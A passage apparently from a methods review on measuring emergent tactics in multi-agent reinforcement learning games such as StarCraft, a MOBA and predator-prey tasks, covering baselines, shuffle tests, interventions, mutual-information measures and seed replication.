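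Palmas describes the policy as protecting the most valuable zone first, and illustrates this with a snapshot and a video. A count of which drones the policy shot down would be stronger evidence, but it would have to allow for sensor errors. Only a tenth of the drones carry the most powerful explosive, and the sensors misidentify many of the others, so at the error rates Palmas gives, fewer than a third of the drones that appear to carry it actually do.

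Teams whose units act separately provide more explicit examples. In *SMAClite*, Michalski, Christianos and Albrecht (2023) rebuilt the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge as a lighter program and described how trained teams fought in it. In a battle with Stalkers and Zealots on both sides, one team first shot the enemy Stalkers, which deal more damage per second. In another battle, where each side had Marines, Marauders and a Medivac (an aircraft that heals), the team shot the Marauders first and the Medivac last.

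The team left the Medivac, the enemy's healer, until last because of how the reward worked. The team earned reward for all the health its attacks removed, including health that the Medivac had just restored. It even stopped shooting at damaged enemies so that the Medivac could heal them. Its total reward averaged 24.6, compared with the 20 available for destroying an army that never heals. If $V$ is the reward as written, the Medivac was the opposite of a key opponent, because removing it early would have lowered the team's total reward.

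In the original StarCraft version of this battle, healing reduces the team's reward. *Learning Implicit Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a team of separately acting agents that shot the Marines first there, especially those attacking its own Medivac. It attributes this order to Marines being fragile and dealing more damage overall. Michalski and colleagues explain the opposite order by saying that Marauders hit harder. The different programs and rewards may account for the contrast, but both descriptions rest on watching selected policies or battles, and it is easy to find a plausible reason for almost any order after the fact.

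Designers sometimes teach target priorities directly. *DRG-MAPPO* (2026), a study of simulated air combat, adds a training task that teaches each aircraft to predict which target a hand-written score ranks first. The score favours enemies that friendly missiles are already tracking, so any focus fire that results is not emergent. Without such help, a policy may settle on lesser targets. A StarCraft II agent in *A Framework for Understanding and Visualizing Strategies of RL Agents* (2022) attacked secondary objectives without following through on the main one.

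### A ten-hero game won with few stuns

*Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (Kieto, 2026) contains the most detailed measurements of disabling. The game is a multiplayer online battle arena, in which two teams of five heroes fight along three lanes lined with defensive towers. Computer-controlled soldiers advance along the lanes in waves, and a team wins by destroying the enemy's main building. The heroes have different roles, such as support and tank, and their abilities include stuns and heals.

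Kieto's five heroes use a shared network, which is less centralised than BiCNet. The opponent was PufferNet, the policy that comes with the game.

Kieto's policy trained only in a learned simulator, a second network that predicts how the game's 206 units will change when all ten heroes act. Recordings of the policy's play in the real game kept improving the simulator, and test matches in the real game identified the best policy so far. Further training had to stay close to that policy.

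The test matches were essential because in earlier runs the policy's win rate in real games collapsed within four to six updates, and the simulated rewards did not show the decline. Kills and deaths in real games also fell, because the policy was learning to avoid fights. The simulator gave too much reward for gaining experience safely, and the reward at that stage also penalised dying. The collapses stopped after Kieto removed the penalty and kept the policy close to its best earlier version.

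The final policy won 421 of 600 real games (70.2%) as the radiant side and none of 600 as the other side, dire. Radiant has a large advantage between these players, winning all 300 games when PufferNet played itself. Playing radiant did not guarantee a win, however, since an untrained policy lost or ran out of time in all 300 of its games on that side. PufferNet was still clearly the stronger player, and it won its radiant games in less than half the time the final policy took.

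To find out how the policy was winning, Kieto recorded 20 radiant games by each player.

| Behaviour in real games | Kieto's policy | PufferNet |
|---|---|---|
| Time with at least three heroes close together | 9% | 54% |
| Enemy hero deaths preceded by a stun | 7% | 26% |
| Allies reached by each of the support hero's heals | 0.13 | 0.83 |
| Enemy heroes killed per game | 9.4 | 35.7 |
| Enemy towers destroyed per game | 9.95 | 6.2 |

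Kieto's policy won by spreading its heroes over the whole map and wearing down the towers, mostly with fewer than one hero nearby when a tower fell. Two heroes rarely fought the same enemy, but they did focus fire when that happened. A stun preceded only about 13 of the policy's roughly 190 kills, or about 7%, compared with 12% for an earlier version that won about half as often. With so few kills, that difference could be chance, but the gap to PufferNet's 26% is too large to be chance.

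Kieto's proposed explanation is that the simulator produced very few stuns. Given the same starting state and the same actions by all ten heroes, it produced 17% as many stuns as the real game, and almost none hit the right hero at the right time. Towers fell at nearly the real rate, so a policy trained there could learn to destroy them, but it had little chance to learn that a stunned enemy is easy to kill. The simulator also produced only 42% as many hero deaths as the real game, which may be why the policy took so many risks and lost 3.3 heroes for every kill.

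The explanation is plausible, but Kieto points out that no intervention has tested it. One could improve the simulator's stuns and see whether the policy starts using them, or remove stuns from the real game and see whether PufferNet's heroes stop fighting as a group. Two findings also fit the explanation less well. The simulator produced twice as many ability casts as the real game, yet the policy used its abilities about as often as PufferNet did. The policy was also already spreading out over the map before Kieto began retraining the simulator on its games, so the retraining strengthened that strategy rather than creating it.

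The reward is another possible explanation, because it gave extra for damaging and destroying towers but not for stuns. But it also rewarded killing heroes, so stuns that led to kills should still have been worth learning. The missing penalty for dying does not explain the heavy losses, since the earlier version trained with the penalty and lost 29 heroes a game, compared with 31 for the final version.

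Kieto's counts show how often a stun came before a kill but not which hero the stun hit. PufferNet's 26% is evidence that it combines stuns with attacks, but it could have reached that figure by stunning whichever enemy was closest.

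## Naming and measuring tactics from recorded play

To find out whether a pattern seen in a replay is a tactic, researchers have to describe it precisely enough for a program to find, then count how often it occurs across many games.

### From a replay to a count

The record of a game should contain, for every time step, each unit's position and health, the action the policy selected for it, and the target of that action. Selected actions and their results should be in separate columns, because a unit may die before it can carry out an order. Targets are easy to leave out. The StarCraft II recordings in *A Framework for Understanding and Visualizing Strategies of RL Agents* included the type of enemy that units had orders to attack, but not which units were firing at which enemies, so nobody could count focus fire in them.

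The next step is to watch a sample of games, preferably chosen at random. If a pattern occurs in 1% of games, a random sample of 20 has only an 18% chance of containing it. Someone who can choose from 1,000 games will find about ten examples, enough for a convincing video. *G2MAF* (2026) uses a fixed rule to choose which recorded battles to illustrate. It ranks the episodes by reward and by measures of movement or task completion, then shows the fifth. This avoids showing the most favourable episode, but one of the chosen episodes is number 834, so the ranking probably covered more than 800 episodes, which would put the fifth in the top 1%.

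After watching, the researcher writes a definition. "Three or more agents hit the same enemy within two seconds" leaves a programmer unsure what counts as a hit and how many times one long attack counts. A full definition might be that an enemy counts as focused if, during a period of at most two seconds, attacks aimed at it by at least three different agents reduce its health. Each enemy would count at most once per game, and damage that spills over from an attack on a neighbour would not count.

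Let $H(e,t,w)$ be the number of different agents that damage enemy $e$ in this way between times $t$ and $t+w$. The number of focused enemies is then

$$F(k,w) = \sum_{e} \mathbf{1}\Big[\max_t H(e,t,w) \ge k\Big]$$

where the bracket is worth 1 if the condition inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The definition above sets $k=3$ and $w=2$. Suppose the record of a short fight contains these hits:

| Enemy | Hits on it |
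|---|---|
| A | unit 1 at 0.0 s, unit 2 at 0.4 s, unit 3 at 1.1 s, unit 4 at 1.8 s |
| B | unit 1 at 3.0 s, unit 2 at 4.2 s, unit 5 at 5.5 s |
| C | unit 3 at 4.0 s, unit 4 at 4.3 s, unit 3 at 5.0 s |
| D | unit 1 at 7.0 s, unit 2 at 7.2 s, unit 3 at 7.9 s |

The definition counts two focused enemies, A and D. Other thresholds give anything from none to all four:

| Agents required | Within 1 s | Within 2 s | Within 3 s |
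|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Researchers who choose the thresholds after seeing the counts can make focus fire look rare or universal. It is safer to set the thresholds beforehand, based on a property of the game such as the time a unit needs between shots, and to publish the counts for every threshold combination in the grid.

The thresholds also determine how often the pattern occurs by chance. If five units each choose one of five enemies at random, at least two of them share a target 96% of the time, at least three 29% of the time and at least four 3% of the time. These figures rise as enemies die. With three enemies left, at least three of the five units share a target 63% of the time, and with two left, at least three always do. A team that kills quickly spends more of the game facing few enemies, so it will score higher on focus fire even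 if its choice of targets is no better.

The remedy is to divide the number of times a tactic occurs by the number of opportunities to use it. For focus fire, an opportunity could be an enemy that at least three agents had in range while at least four enemies were alive. Kieto's stun figures are already adjusted this way because they are shares of enemy hero deaths, but the count of diagonal rows in Lux is not.

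The program should then run on fresh games, because a definition written after watching 20 games will suit those 20. If the pattern occurs in half of 100 fresh games, the true rate could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower; with 1,000 games, the margin shrinks to about three. To find out whether other training runs would learn the same tactic, researchers need to train several policies rather than record more games from one. The same program can count the pattern in other policies and in saved copies of the original from earlier in training, ideally playing from the same starting positions against the same opponents.

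### Events defined by hand

Hill (2025), in *Co-Evolving Complexity*, counted four hand-defined events in a small defence game. Four defenders move left and right along one end of a ten-lane board, while an attacker creates units that advance towards them. The defenders lose if a unit gets past them or any defender dies. They share a network but have no central controller, though each defender's observation includes its teammates' state. The attacker is a single network that chooses each new unit's lane and abilities but cannot steer the unit afterwards. Both sides learned together for 500 games, and Hill repeated the training 100 times, an unusually large number.

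| Event | Definition | Trained, share of games | Random play, share of games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreading | No two defenders share a lane for at least 5 steps in a row | 92.6% | 0.8% |
| Focusing | At least three defenders share a lane for at least 2 steps in a row | 81.4% | 0.5% |
| Flanking | The attacker creates units in the two leftmost and the two rightmost lanes within 2 steps | 94.0% | 10.3% |
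| Tandem | The attacker creates a unit in the lane it used one step earlier | 98.2% | 6.7% |

The reward has no term for any of these events, so they could be emergent strategies. But an event can meet the definition of a tactic without being that tactic. Three defenders in one lane count as focusing even if the lane has no enemies and nobody shoots, and defenders count as spreading even if they leave the threatened lanes uncovered. Hill describes defenders gathering to concentrate fire on a dangerous unit. This may well happen, but the 81.4% figure is based only on the defenders' positions.

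Random play is a weak baseline for these counts. Random games lasted 19 steps on average and trained games 83, so the trained teams had over four times as many chances to trigger each event. Length explains only a small part of the gap, since the trained defenders still spread about 80 times as often per step. The larger problem is that random players do nothing consistently, so almost any steady habit will distinguish a trained team from them. Four defenders who stood still in separate lanes would score 100% on spreading. Random defenders spread in only 0.8% of games, which is surprisingly low because four defenders placed at random on ten lanes would all be in different lanes about half the time. The starting positions or the counting code may be responsible.

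The attacker's apparent tactics may be due to chance. An attacker that created a unit in a random lane at every step would place two consecutive units in the same lane 10% of the time and at opposite edges 8% of the time, producing about 8.2 tandems and 6.6 flanks over 83 steps. The trained attackers averaged 8.0 and 4.9. They may therefore have learned little more than to create affordable units all the time, while random attackers probably kept choosing units they could not pay for. If the trained attackers created units at only a random half of the steps, however, chance would produce about two tandems per game, and eight would be strong evidence of a tactic. Counting tandems as a share of consecutive pairs of units would distinguish between these possibilities.

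Hill also has a better baseline for the defenders, a team that trained against an attacker acting at random. These defenders survived for 216 steps on average, so they were competent and had more time to use either tactic, yet they spread in only 13.2% of games and focused in 9.3%. This is good evidence that the learning attacker changed how defenders play, but a random attacker also gives defenders less reason to spread out or gather. Playing both teams against the same recorded attacks would separate the effect of training from the effect of the attacker they faced.

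Hand-written definitions of tactics can detect only tactics that someone thought of in advance. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *HLSMAC*, designed 12 StarCraft II scenarios around classical Chinese stratagems and expected most teams to fail unless they followed the stratagem. They tested 21 learning methods, mostly for teams whose units act separately. In one scenario, the intended plan was to burrow underground and surprise the enemy base. One method won 93% of its games there without following the plan, so counting uses of the intended tactic would not have shown what that team did instead.

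Counting how often a team uses an ability can mislead in the opposite direction. In another scenario, expert players trap the enemy by lowering and raising, once each, the supply depots that serve as their gates. The learned teams played worse but usually lowered and raised the depots hundreds of times, with no clear purpose.

Hong and colleagues also measured whether units advanced on a critical target, such as the enemy's main building. One measure counts the units that come within a set distance of it, for example six map units. Another compares a unit's overall displacement $\vec{v}$, from its first position to its last, with the straight line $\vec{t}$ from its first position to the target:

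$$\frac{\vec{v} \cdot \vec{t}}{\lVert \vec{t} \rVert^2}$$

A unit that ends at the target scores 1, but one that raids the target and returns to its starting point scores 0, the same as a unit that never moved. This measure would therefore miss a hit-and-run tactic.

### Letting a program group the games

Clustering reduces the dependence on prior ideas by sorting recorded games into groups before anyone names a tactic. *A Framework for Understanding and Visualizing Strategies of RL Agents* is an early example from 2022. In its StarCraft II task, a team must destroy an enemy command centre, which siege tanks sometimes guard. Two smaller objectives lie on the way, each a guarded building, and capturing one usually brings reinforcements. One network takes the whole map as input and acts as a central controller. Its control is coarse because all units of the same type, such as the Marines, receive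 the same order.

The researchers recorded 1,000 games each by this policy, by a hand-written expert and by a player choosing random orders. Their method then worked in four steps:

1. A program described every time step with 51 features, such as whether the command centre had defenders or whether ground units were advancing on it.
2. It converted each game into a list of several thousand numbers. For features of the situation, the numbers record how often each one held, with more weight on the early part of the game. For features of the team's actions, they record which ones tended to follow which, and how closely.
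3. A clustering algorithm merged the most similar games step by step, and a score for how well the groups were separated selected the number of groups, which was four.
4. For each group, the program filled in two sentence templates, "in situation C, the team does A" and "the team does A until G is achieved", and looked for the versions that best distinguished the group from random play.

The score in the last step compares $p$, the share of games in the group that fit a sentence, with $q$, the share of random games that do. If $p$ is at least as large as $q$, the score is

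$$p \ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

It is high when a sentence fits most games in the group and hardly any random ones.

The hand-written expert was a useful test because the researchers knew its rules. One of its groups correctly reflected the rule of capturing a Starport, which supplies aircraft, and then attacking the command centre with the aircraft while the ground units wait. But the researchers had chosen the 51 features partly by looking at the expert's rules, so their expectations still influenced what the method could find.

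The learned policy used a similar tactic in 158 of the 900 clustered games. It captured the Starport and sent aircraft, which the enemy could not shoot down, against the command centre. Aircraft appeared in all of these games, compared with 5% of random games, and the command centre fell in 70%, compared with 4%. This is reasonably good evidence of a tactic, but the grouping partly reflects the starting conditions, because only about half of all games had a Starport to capture.

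The researchers also report that the policy attacked defenders before the objective they were guarding. In one group of games, it captured the smaller objectives and then ordered its ground units to attack the siege tanks protecting the command centre. That would be an example of a central controller targeting the units on which the enemy's defence depends, but the evidence is very thin. The text lists 205 games for this group and two for another, but the researchers almost certainly swapped the two labels. The shares given for the supposedly large group are all 50% or 100%, as they would be for two games, while those for the supposed pair include 85% and 96%, which are impossible with two games. The policy also captured both smaller objectives in every game of the supposedly large group, but in only 5% of its games overall. If the labels were swapped, the finding is based on two games, and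 the policy ordered the attack on the tanks in only one of them.

The sentence about the tanks nevertheless has one of the highest scores. The random player captured both smaller objectives in only 1% of its games, so it almost never reached the situation that the sentence describes. The score therefore mostly reflects how far the policy got, and is weak evidence of which target it preferred once it was there. Attacking the guards first at the smaller objectives is also unsurprising, because the game removes the building and sends the reinforcements once the guards are dead, so the rules lead a team to kill them.

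Clustering can also show how the use of a tactic changes during training. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, studied Capture the Flag, in which teams of two try to steal each other's flags. Each agent acted and learned separately. A program cut the games into two-second pieces and sorted them into 32 groups, many of which the researchers could recognise, such as following a teammate or waiting in the opponents' base. Waiting in the opponents' base appeared early in the 450,000 training games. Following a teammate became very common midway and then mostly disappeared, so counting only at the end of training would have missed it. Every game used a new random map, so the layout of any one map could not have produced the patterns.

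The groups still need names, and a name can suggest a purpose that the data do not show. "Following a teammate" might mean that one agent was escorting the other, or that both were heading for the same flag.

### Measuring how the team works together

Process measures describe how a team cooperates without requiring a researcher to name a tactic first. In *Coordination Matters*, Cardei, Landers and Doryab (2026) measure how much agents get in each other's way, how well they complete joint tasks, how they divide the work, and how much effort they waste. For each environment, a researcher identifies the moments when the agents' choices depend on one another, chooses which events to count then, and interprets the counts alongside the reward.

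In the main test, agents choose among tasks scattered over a map. If several agents choose the same task, the nearest one gets it and the others lose a turn, so when three agents choose one task, there is one conflict and two agents are idle. The program records the choices before it resolves the conflict because the mistake would otherwise be missing from the log.

Cardei and colleagues compared learning methods ranging from a central Q-learner to fully independent agents. Of 276 pairs of trained teams, 121 earned average rewards within 1% of each other. In 31 of those 121 pairs, one team had at least twice as many conflicts as the other, which shows that similar rewards can come from different teamwork. The 31 pairs are not independent, since one unusual method can appear in up to eight pairs for the same map and team size, and a twofold difference may be trivial if conflicts are rare.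 Adding a penalty for conflicts to the training of three methods reduced the conflict rate by 22%, 12% and 4%, and changed the task reward by less than 0.4%.

A low rate of interference can mean that a team is doing very little. In a simulated warehouse, robots trained with MAPPO hardly ever blocked one another, but they made only 0.12 deliveries per episode. Robots trained with IPPO, in which each agent learns independently, had about 14 times the rate of blocked moves but made 2.7 deliveries per episode.

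These measures also don't identify the tactic, and the same event can be good in one game and bad in another. For example, it is wasteful for several agents to choose the same task in the task-allocation test, but several units choosing the same enemy is a useful tactic called focus fire. Researchers have to decide beforehand whether to count such overlap as good or bad, and Cardei and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the measures takes judgement.

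### What players notice

People can recognise patterns that nobody thought to define, but they often disagree about what they saw. In *Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games*, Hösch, Sestini and colleagues (2026) asked 15 people to play a two-against-two shooter in which a team wins by holding a zone for eight seconds. One of the three computer teams used a shared network. After playing against this team, one participant wrote "No signs of coordination". Another wrote that the two opponents worked as a unit, one in front and one behind, and seemed to focus their fire on one player.

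Both descriptions could be accurate, since the participants played different games and each saw only part of the action. The apparent focus fire could also have been uncoordinated, because two opponents who can see only one player will both shoot at that player. Hösch and colleagues logged shots, hits, damage and kills. A count of how often both opponents hit the same player within two seconds, when both players were in view, would be better evidence than either comment.

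Players also remember exceptions. One said that a computer team had used much the same strategy in every round except one, when it sneaked up from behind, which "felt very human". That team followed hand-written rules for retreating, holding the zone, fighting and moving towards the zone. The ambush was probably an accident of these rules, but a highlight video would likely include it.

Observers can correctly identify a pattern without knowing where it came from. In the third team, a large language model acted as a central planner, choosing one of four trained skills for each agent about twice a second. One player noticed that one opponent always stayed inside the zone while the other remained outside. The pattern was probably real, but it was not an emergent strategy, because the model's written instructions specified this division.

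Observers are most useful early on, when the researcher is still looking for patterns to define. They should watch replays from several policies, including weak ones, and write down what they see before learning which policy produced each replay. If they describe the same manoeuvre in replays from both well-trained and barely trained policies, it is more likely to come from the map or the rules than from training.

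## Testing whether a measured pattern is coordination

Five units that each shoot at the nearest enemy will often shoot at the same one, which looks like focus fire in a replay. Counting shared targets more carefully won't distinguish the two, because the count covers what the units did but not what their choices depended on. Researchers can find that out by comparing the team with units that cannot coordinate, or by changing something in the game and seeing which choices change.

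### What coordination means when one network chooses

Separate agents coordinate when they adjust to one another. A central controller has no partner to adjust to, so coordination has to be defined by the orders it gives. A workable definition is that units are coordinated when a unit's order depends on its teammates' positions or orders in a way that the unit's own situation does not explain.

Let $X_i$ be the situation of unit $i$: its position, its health and the enemies around it, but not its teammates. If $A_i$ and $A_j$ are the actions of two units, the conditional mutual information

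$$I(A_i; A_j \mid X_i)$$

is the number of bits by which knowing unit $j$'s action improves a prediction of unit $i$'s action for someone who already knows $X_i$. It is zero if unit $i$'s order depends only on $X_i$ and a random draw of its own. Suppose two enemies are equally near and equally dangerous. If the controller picks one at random and sends both units after it, the measure gives 1 bit. If it draws a target for each unit separately, the measure gives 0.

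*Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (2026) defines a similar measure that conditions on both agents' current observations. This suits agents that each see only part of the map. But the measure would always be zero for a factorised controller that reads the whole map, because such a policy samples each agent's action independently given the map, even when the actions fit together well. $X_i$ therefore has to leave out the teammates.

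The number can overstate or understate coordination. If $X_i$ omits something that both units respond to, such as an enemy's low health, the units will seem to depend on each other. Atif and colleagues ran into this in their predator-prey game, where predators that broke ties by taking the first action on the list, a move to the right, showed more dependence between their moves than predators that broke ties at random. This held in all 12 combinations of learning method and setting on the large grid, yet none of these teams coordinated by the researchers' definition. Conversely, two units that always attack the left-hand enemy score 0 bits even though their choices fit perfectly, because their actions never vary, so a fixed convention like this needs a different test.

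### Comparison with simple rules

The easiest test is to have units that follow a simple rule, such as "attack the nearest enemy" or "attack the weakest enemy", play the same opponents as the trained units from the same kinds of starting position. The same program then counts the tactic in both sets of games.

In an invented example, a trained team attacks the key enemy, the one most worth removing for the effort, first in 120 of 200 games, or 60%. Units following the nearest-target rule do so in 110 of another 200 games, or 55%. The difference and its 95% interval are

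$$0.05 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.60 \times 0.40}{200} + \frac{0.55 \times 0.45}{200}} \approx 0.05 \pm 0.097$$

The true difference could plausibly be anything from −4.7 to 14.7 percentage points, so the researcher can't conclude from these games either that the team prefers the key enemy or that it follows the rule. The researcher would need about 1,500 games of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points.

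Choosing the starting positions well reduces the number of games needed. In 55% of these games the nearest-target rule leads to the key enemy, so both explanations predict the same first attack. If every game starts with an enemy other than the key one nearest to all the units, the rule will hardly ever lead to the key enemy first, and a team that attacks the key enemy first in even a fifth of games is clearly doing something other than following the rule. The starting positions should also ensure that the weakest enemy is not the key one.

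Random play is a weak baseline here too. On the small grid, Atif and colleagues found that trained predators were together at a capture more often than random predators in 20 of 24 combinations of opponents and settings. But the trained predators mostly approached from the same side, and in 21 of the 24 combinations they were on opposite sides of the prey less often than random predators. The researchers point out that two predators that each chase the nearest prey would produce this pattern without coordinating.

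Outperforming the simple rules shows only that the team isn't following those rules. Each unit could still be ignoring the others and following a different rule that nobody thought to test.

### Shuffling the records

A researcher can use shuffling to test for a link between two units without guessing the rule behind it. They put one unit's recorded actions in random order, leave its teammate's record alone, and measure the dependence between the two again. After 200 shuffles, they report a link if the real pair shows more dependence than about 95% of the shuffled pairs. If the two records are unrelated, the test should still produce a false link about 5% of the time.

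Papadopoulos and Psannis (2026), in *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, applied the permutation test to agents that had never interacted. They trained separate learners for 12,000 rounds, some in a social dilemma and some in a race that rewards coordination, and then paired agents from different runs. For each pair, they measured how much one agent's action helped predict the other's next action, given the other's current one. The true influence was zero, but the test reported a link in all 2,000 pairs from the social dilemma and in 1,999 of 2,000 from the race.

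The false alarms occurred because the agents explored less as they trained. Each began by choosing almost at random between two actions and ended by nearly always choosing the same one. Unusual actions by one agent were therefore more common early in training, when the other agent's actions also varied. Shuffling one agent's record spread its early variety across the whole run and removed this shared pattern, so the real pair always looked more closely linked than the shuffled ones. Giving every agent its own exploration schedule did not help. Shifting one record in time instead of shuffling it also failed, with false alarms in 100% and 98.2% of pairs.

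Papadopoulos and Psannis compared several remedies. One drops the first 8,000 rounds, by which time exploration has reached its final level. Another keeps all the rounds but shuffles only within 32 blocks of 375 rounds, so that the shuffled record changes over time as the real one does. A sound test would give about 5% in every cell.

| False alarms | Dilemma, one learner per run | Dilemma, four learners | Race, four learners |
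|---|---|---|---|
| Early rounds dropped | 3.05% | 8.20% | 11.80% |
| Shuffled within blocks | 5.25% | 9.80% | 5.50% |

Shuffling within blocks is generally the better choice, but it did not bring the false-alarm rate down to 5% with four learners in the dilemma. It also fails when behaviour changes quickly. The rate rose to 31.75% in artificial records whose averages changed a lot within each block.

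The corrected tests also miss weak links. When one agent copied the other's previous action 4% of the time, shuffling within blocks detected the link in 82.5% of pairs, and dropping the early rounds detected it in 48.5%. When the agent copied 2% of the time, both tests missed most of the links. A negative result is therefore poor evidence that two agents act independently.

These failures concern records made during training, and Papadopoulos and Psannis exclude runs analysed after learning has settled. But they also reproduced the failure with artificial sequences that involved no learning, only averages that drifted over time. Averages also drift during a battle when the policy is fixed, because every unit has fewer targets to choose from as enemies die and the armies close in. Shuffling over a whole battle could therefore make units that ignore each other appear linked.

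A safer shuffle test for focus fire swaps a unit's targets only between moments from different games in which its own situation was similar, with the same enemies alive and the same one nearest. A tendency to attack the nearest enemy then affects the real and shuffled records equally, so any extra dependence between the units' targets in the real records has to come from something else. This directly tests whether $I(A_i; A_j \mid X_i)$ is above zero, and it has the same weakness, because both units may respond to a cue that the matching left out.

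### Replacing or freezing one unit

Interfering with the game gives stronger evidence than analysing records of it. When the agents are separate, the researcher can replace one with an agent from another training run or one that moves at random. With a central controller, the researcher can override the orders to one unit, either freezing it or moving it at random, while the controller directs the rest. For example, if the diagonal row of workers in Lux is a coordinated formation, freezing a worker just behind the row should make a different one fill the next gap.

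A drop in the team's results is not enough, since a team that loses a useful member does worse even if nobody was coordinating. Atif and colleagues allow for this by asking whether a pair beats its parts. Suppose two random predators make 2 captures per 100 steps, and each trained predator makes 5 with a random partner. Each then adds 3, so two trained predators that ignore each other should make about 8 together. In symbols, with $C$ for the capture rate, $R$ for a random predator and 1 and 2 for the trained ones, the gain from hunting together is

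$$G = (C_{12} - C_{RR}) - (C_{1R} - C_{RR}) - (C_{R2} - C_{RR})$$

The pair beat its parts in only 2 of the 24 combinations on the small grid and in none on the large one. Both gains disappeared when the predators always took their best move instead of moving randomly 10% of the time.

The joint version, the true central controller in that study, did better with faster prey and unlimited stamina, the setting where it had also caught prey much sooner. Its predators outperformed their parts and flanked the prey more often than those of the averaging version. In a later check, they were together at captures no more often than random predators, so Atif and colleagues did not count this as full coordination. That seems strict, because two predators can cut off a fast prey from different directions without both being next to it when one catches it.

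Comparing a team's result with the sum of its units' separate results is a less reliable test of coordination in a battle. Two units that ignore each other can still do better together than that sum, because every enemy that one of them kills stops shooting at the other. A fairer test replaces one unit with another of the same type that always attacks the nearest enemy. If the team does just as well, whatever the original unit did beyond attacking the nearest enemy made no difference to the result.

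Pairing units with partners from other training runs can reveal fixed conventions. Two units that always go left score 0 bits, but if the units from another run always go right, a mixed pair will fail every time.

### Hiding the teammates

A unit whose orders depend on its teammates should behave differently when the policy has no information about them. Grupen (2023), in *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, tested this with three pursuers chasing a faster evader on a map that wraps around at the edges. Each pursuer had its own network and learned separately, so the teams were not centrally controlled. He compared four kinds of pursuer, lowering their speed relative to the evader's until they failed.

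| Pursuers | What each one takes into account | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy rule | The evader | Success drops once the evader is as fast as they are |
| Learned, teammates hidden | Itself and the evader | Fail at 0.8 of the evader's speed |
| Pincer rule | Everyone, in order to encircle the evader | Fail at 0.8 |
| Learned, teammates visible | Everyone | Succeed at 0.5 |

The most informative comparison is between the two learned teams, because they trained by the same method and differed in whether they could see their teammates. The pursuers that could not see their teammates still coordinated to some extent, because they had learned fixed roles in which each caught the evader from the same angle every time. The gap between 0.8 and 0.5 is therefore an estimate of how much reacting to teammates adds to fixed roles, although a team that trains with less information may also learn less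 well.

Grupen also measured the mutual information between one pursuer's action and another's next action. It reached 0.375 bits per step for the full method and at most 0.15 for the others. This is weaker evidence than the captures, because the measure doesn't account for all three pursuers reacting to the same evader. It even rose slightly for slow greedy pursuers, which chase in a straight line and ignore one another. In one such chase, the three pursuers happened to form a triangle around the evader for 60 steps, which Grupen calls "phantom coordination".

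Retraining without teammates shows what agents could have learned alone, but testing what a trained policy relies on requires changing its input while it plays. Grupen did this with pairs of simulated cooks whose networks first estimated interpretable facts, such as the teammate's position and direction, and then chose actions from those estimates alone. In a kitchen with a full set of equipment on each side, some pairs had learned to divide the work and others to cook separately. When he overwrote the estimates about the teammate, the reward collapsed for a pair that divided the work and hardly changed for a pair that cooked separately. In a kitchen where the cooks had to pass items across a counter, the reward fell almost to zero for every policy.

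A network may fail on an overwritten input simply because it had not encountered such an input in training. Grupen checked this for the most important fact, the direction the teammate was facing. He replaced the estimate with the direction the teammate had faced most often, which was a familiar input, and then with less common ones. Performance dropped in both cases, so unfamiliar input was not the explanation. When he trained new cooks without that fact, they came to rely on whether the teammate was holding soup.

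Gupta and colleagues cut the links between agents inside the network, which is a comparable test. If the agents' choices don't need to fit together, the cut should reduce the team's performance only slightly.

For a central controller that reads a map, the researcher can erase one unit's teammates, compute that unit's order, and repeat this for every unit. But the network also receives a map with one survivor at the end of a lost battle, and it may order a retreat for that reason. Moving the teammates to positions they held at another recorded moment keeps the input familiar. With an autoregressive policy, the researcher can instead overwrite the choices already made. In the Wraith battles, where six hits kill, the researcher could vary how many teammates are recorded in the seventh unit's input as having picked the nearest enemy. If the unit's target changes only when that number reaches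 six, the policy is avoiding overkill.

### Moving the ability to another enemy

Moving the key enemy's ability to another enemy can show why the team chose its target, which the tests above cannot. In the invented example, the key enemy is a healer. The researcher transfers its healing to a second enemy, keeps all positions and health values the same, and checks that the second enemy has become the key one. The team attacked the second enemy first in 20% of 200 games before the change and in 58% of another 200 after it. This increase of 38 percentage points, give or take about 9, means that the first attacks moved with the ability. It shows that the team targets enemies by importance, which the comparison with the nearest-target rule could not show.

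This test works only if the policy's input includes the ability. If the input lists only each unit's type, the change doesn't show up in it until the healing starts. In that case, the researcher can swap the two enemies' positions instead, but this moves their health, range and size along with the ability, so the result is harder to interpret.

The test could settle some puzzles in published accounts. Michalski and colleagues described a StarCraft team that left the enemy's healing aircraft until last because healing let the team earn extra reward. If a ground unit did the healing instead, the team should leave that unit until last if the explanation is right. If the team still left the aircraft until last, something else about the aircraft would be responsible.

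Five units that each recognise the healer as important will all attack it even if they ignore one another, so targeting by importance is not enough to show coordination. To test for coordination, the researcher can give the enemy two identical healers at equal distances. Five units choosing independently at even odds would all pick the same healer in $2 \times (1/2)^5$, or about 6%, of games. If they agree far more often, they may be coordinating, or they may each always attack the healer on the left. The researcher can tell which by forcing one unit to attack the healer on the right, because the others will follow it only if they respond to their teammates.

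### Seeds, opponents and written predictions

All of these tests apply to a single trained policy, and another training run with the same settings may produce a different one. Papadopoulos and Psannis trained the same configuration from 100 random seeds and measured how strongly each learner's actions depended on its observations. The values ranged from 0 to 0.918 bits, so a researcher with a single run could have reported a very different value depending on the seed.

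A comparison across seeds needs at least six seeds to reach the usual significance threshold of 0.05. If a measure moves in the same direction in all $n$ seeds, the smallest two-sided p-value that an exact paired test can give is $2/2^n$, which is 0.0625 for five seeds, 0.031 for six and 0.002 for ten. Atif and colleagues used ten seeds and counted a difference only if it went the same way in at least eight, met the threshold after correction for the number of tests, and reached a minimum size, such as 5 percentage points for shares.

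Correcting for multiple tests matters because someone who tests 20 unrelated patterns at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false discovery. Researchers should therefore fix the tactic, baseline and thresholds in advance. Atif and colleagues wrote down twelve time-stamped predictions before they measured coordination. They expected predators to coordinate more when the prey were faster, but that was when the predators caught prey together least often. Without written predictions, a researcher could easily have found a reason to claim that result was expected.

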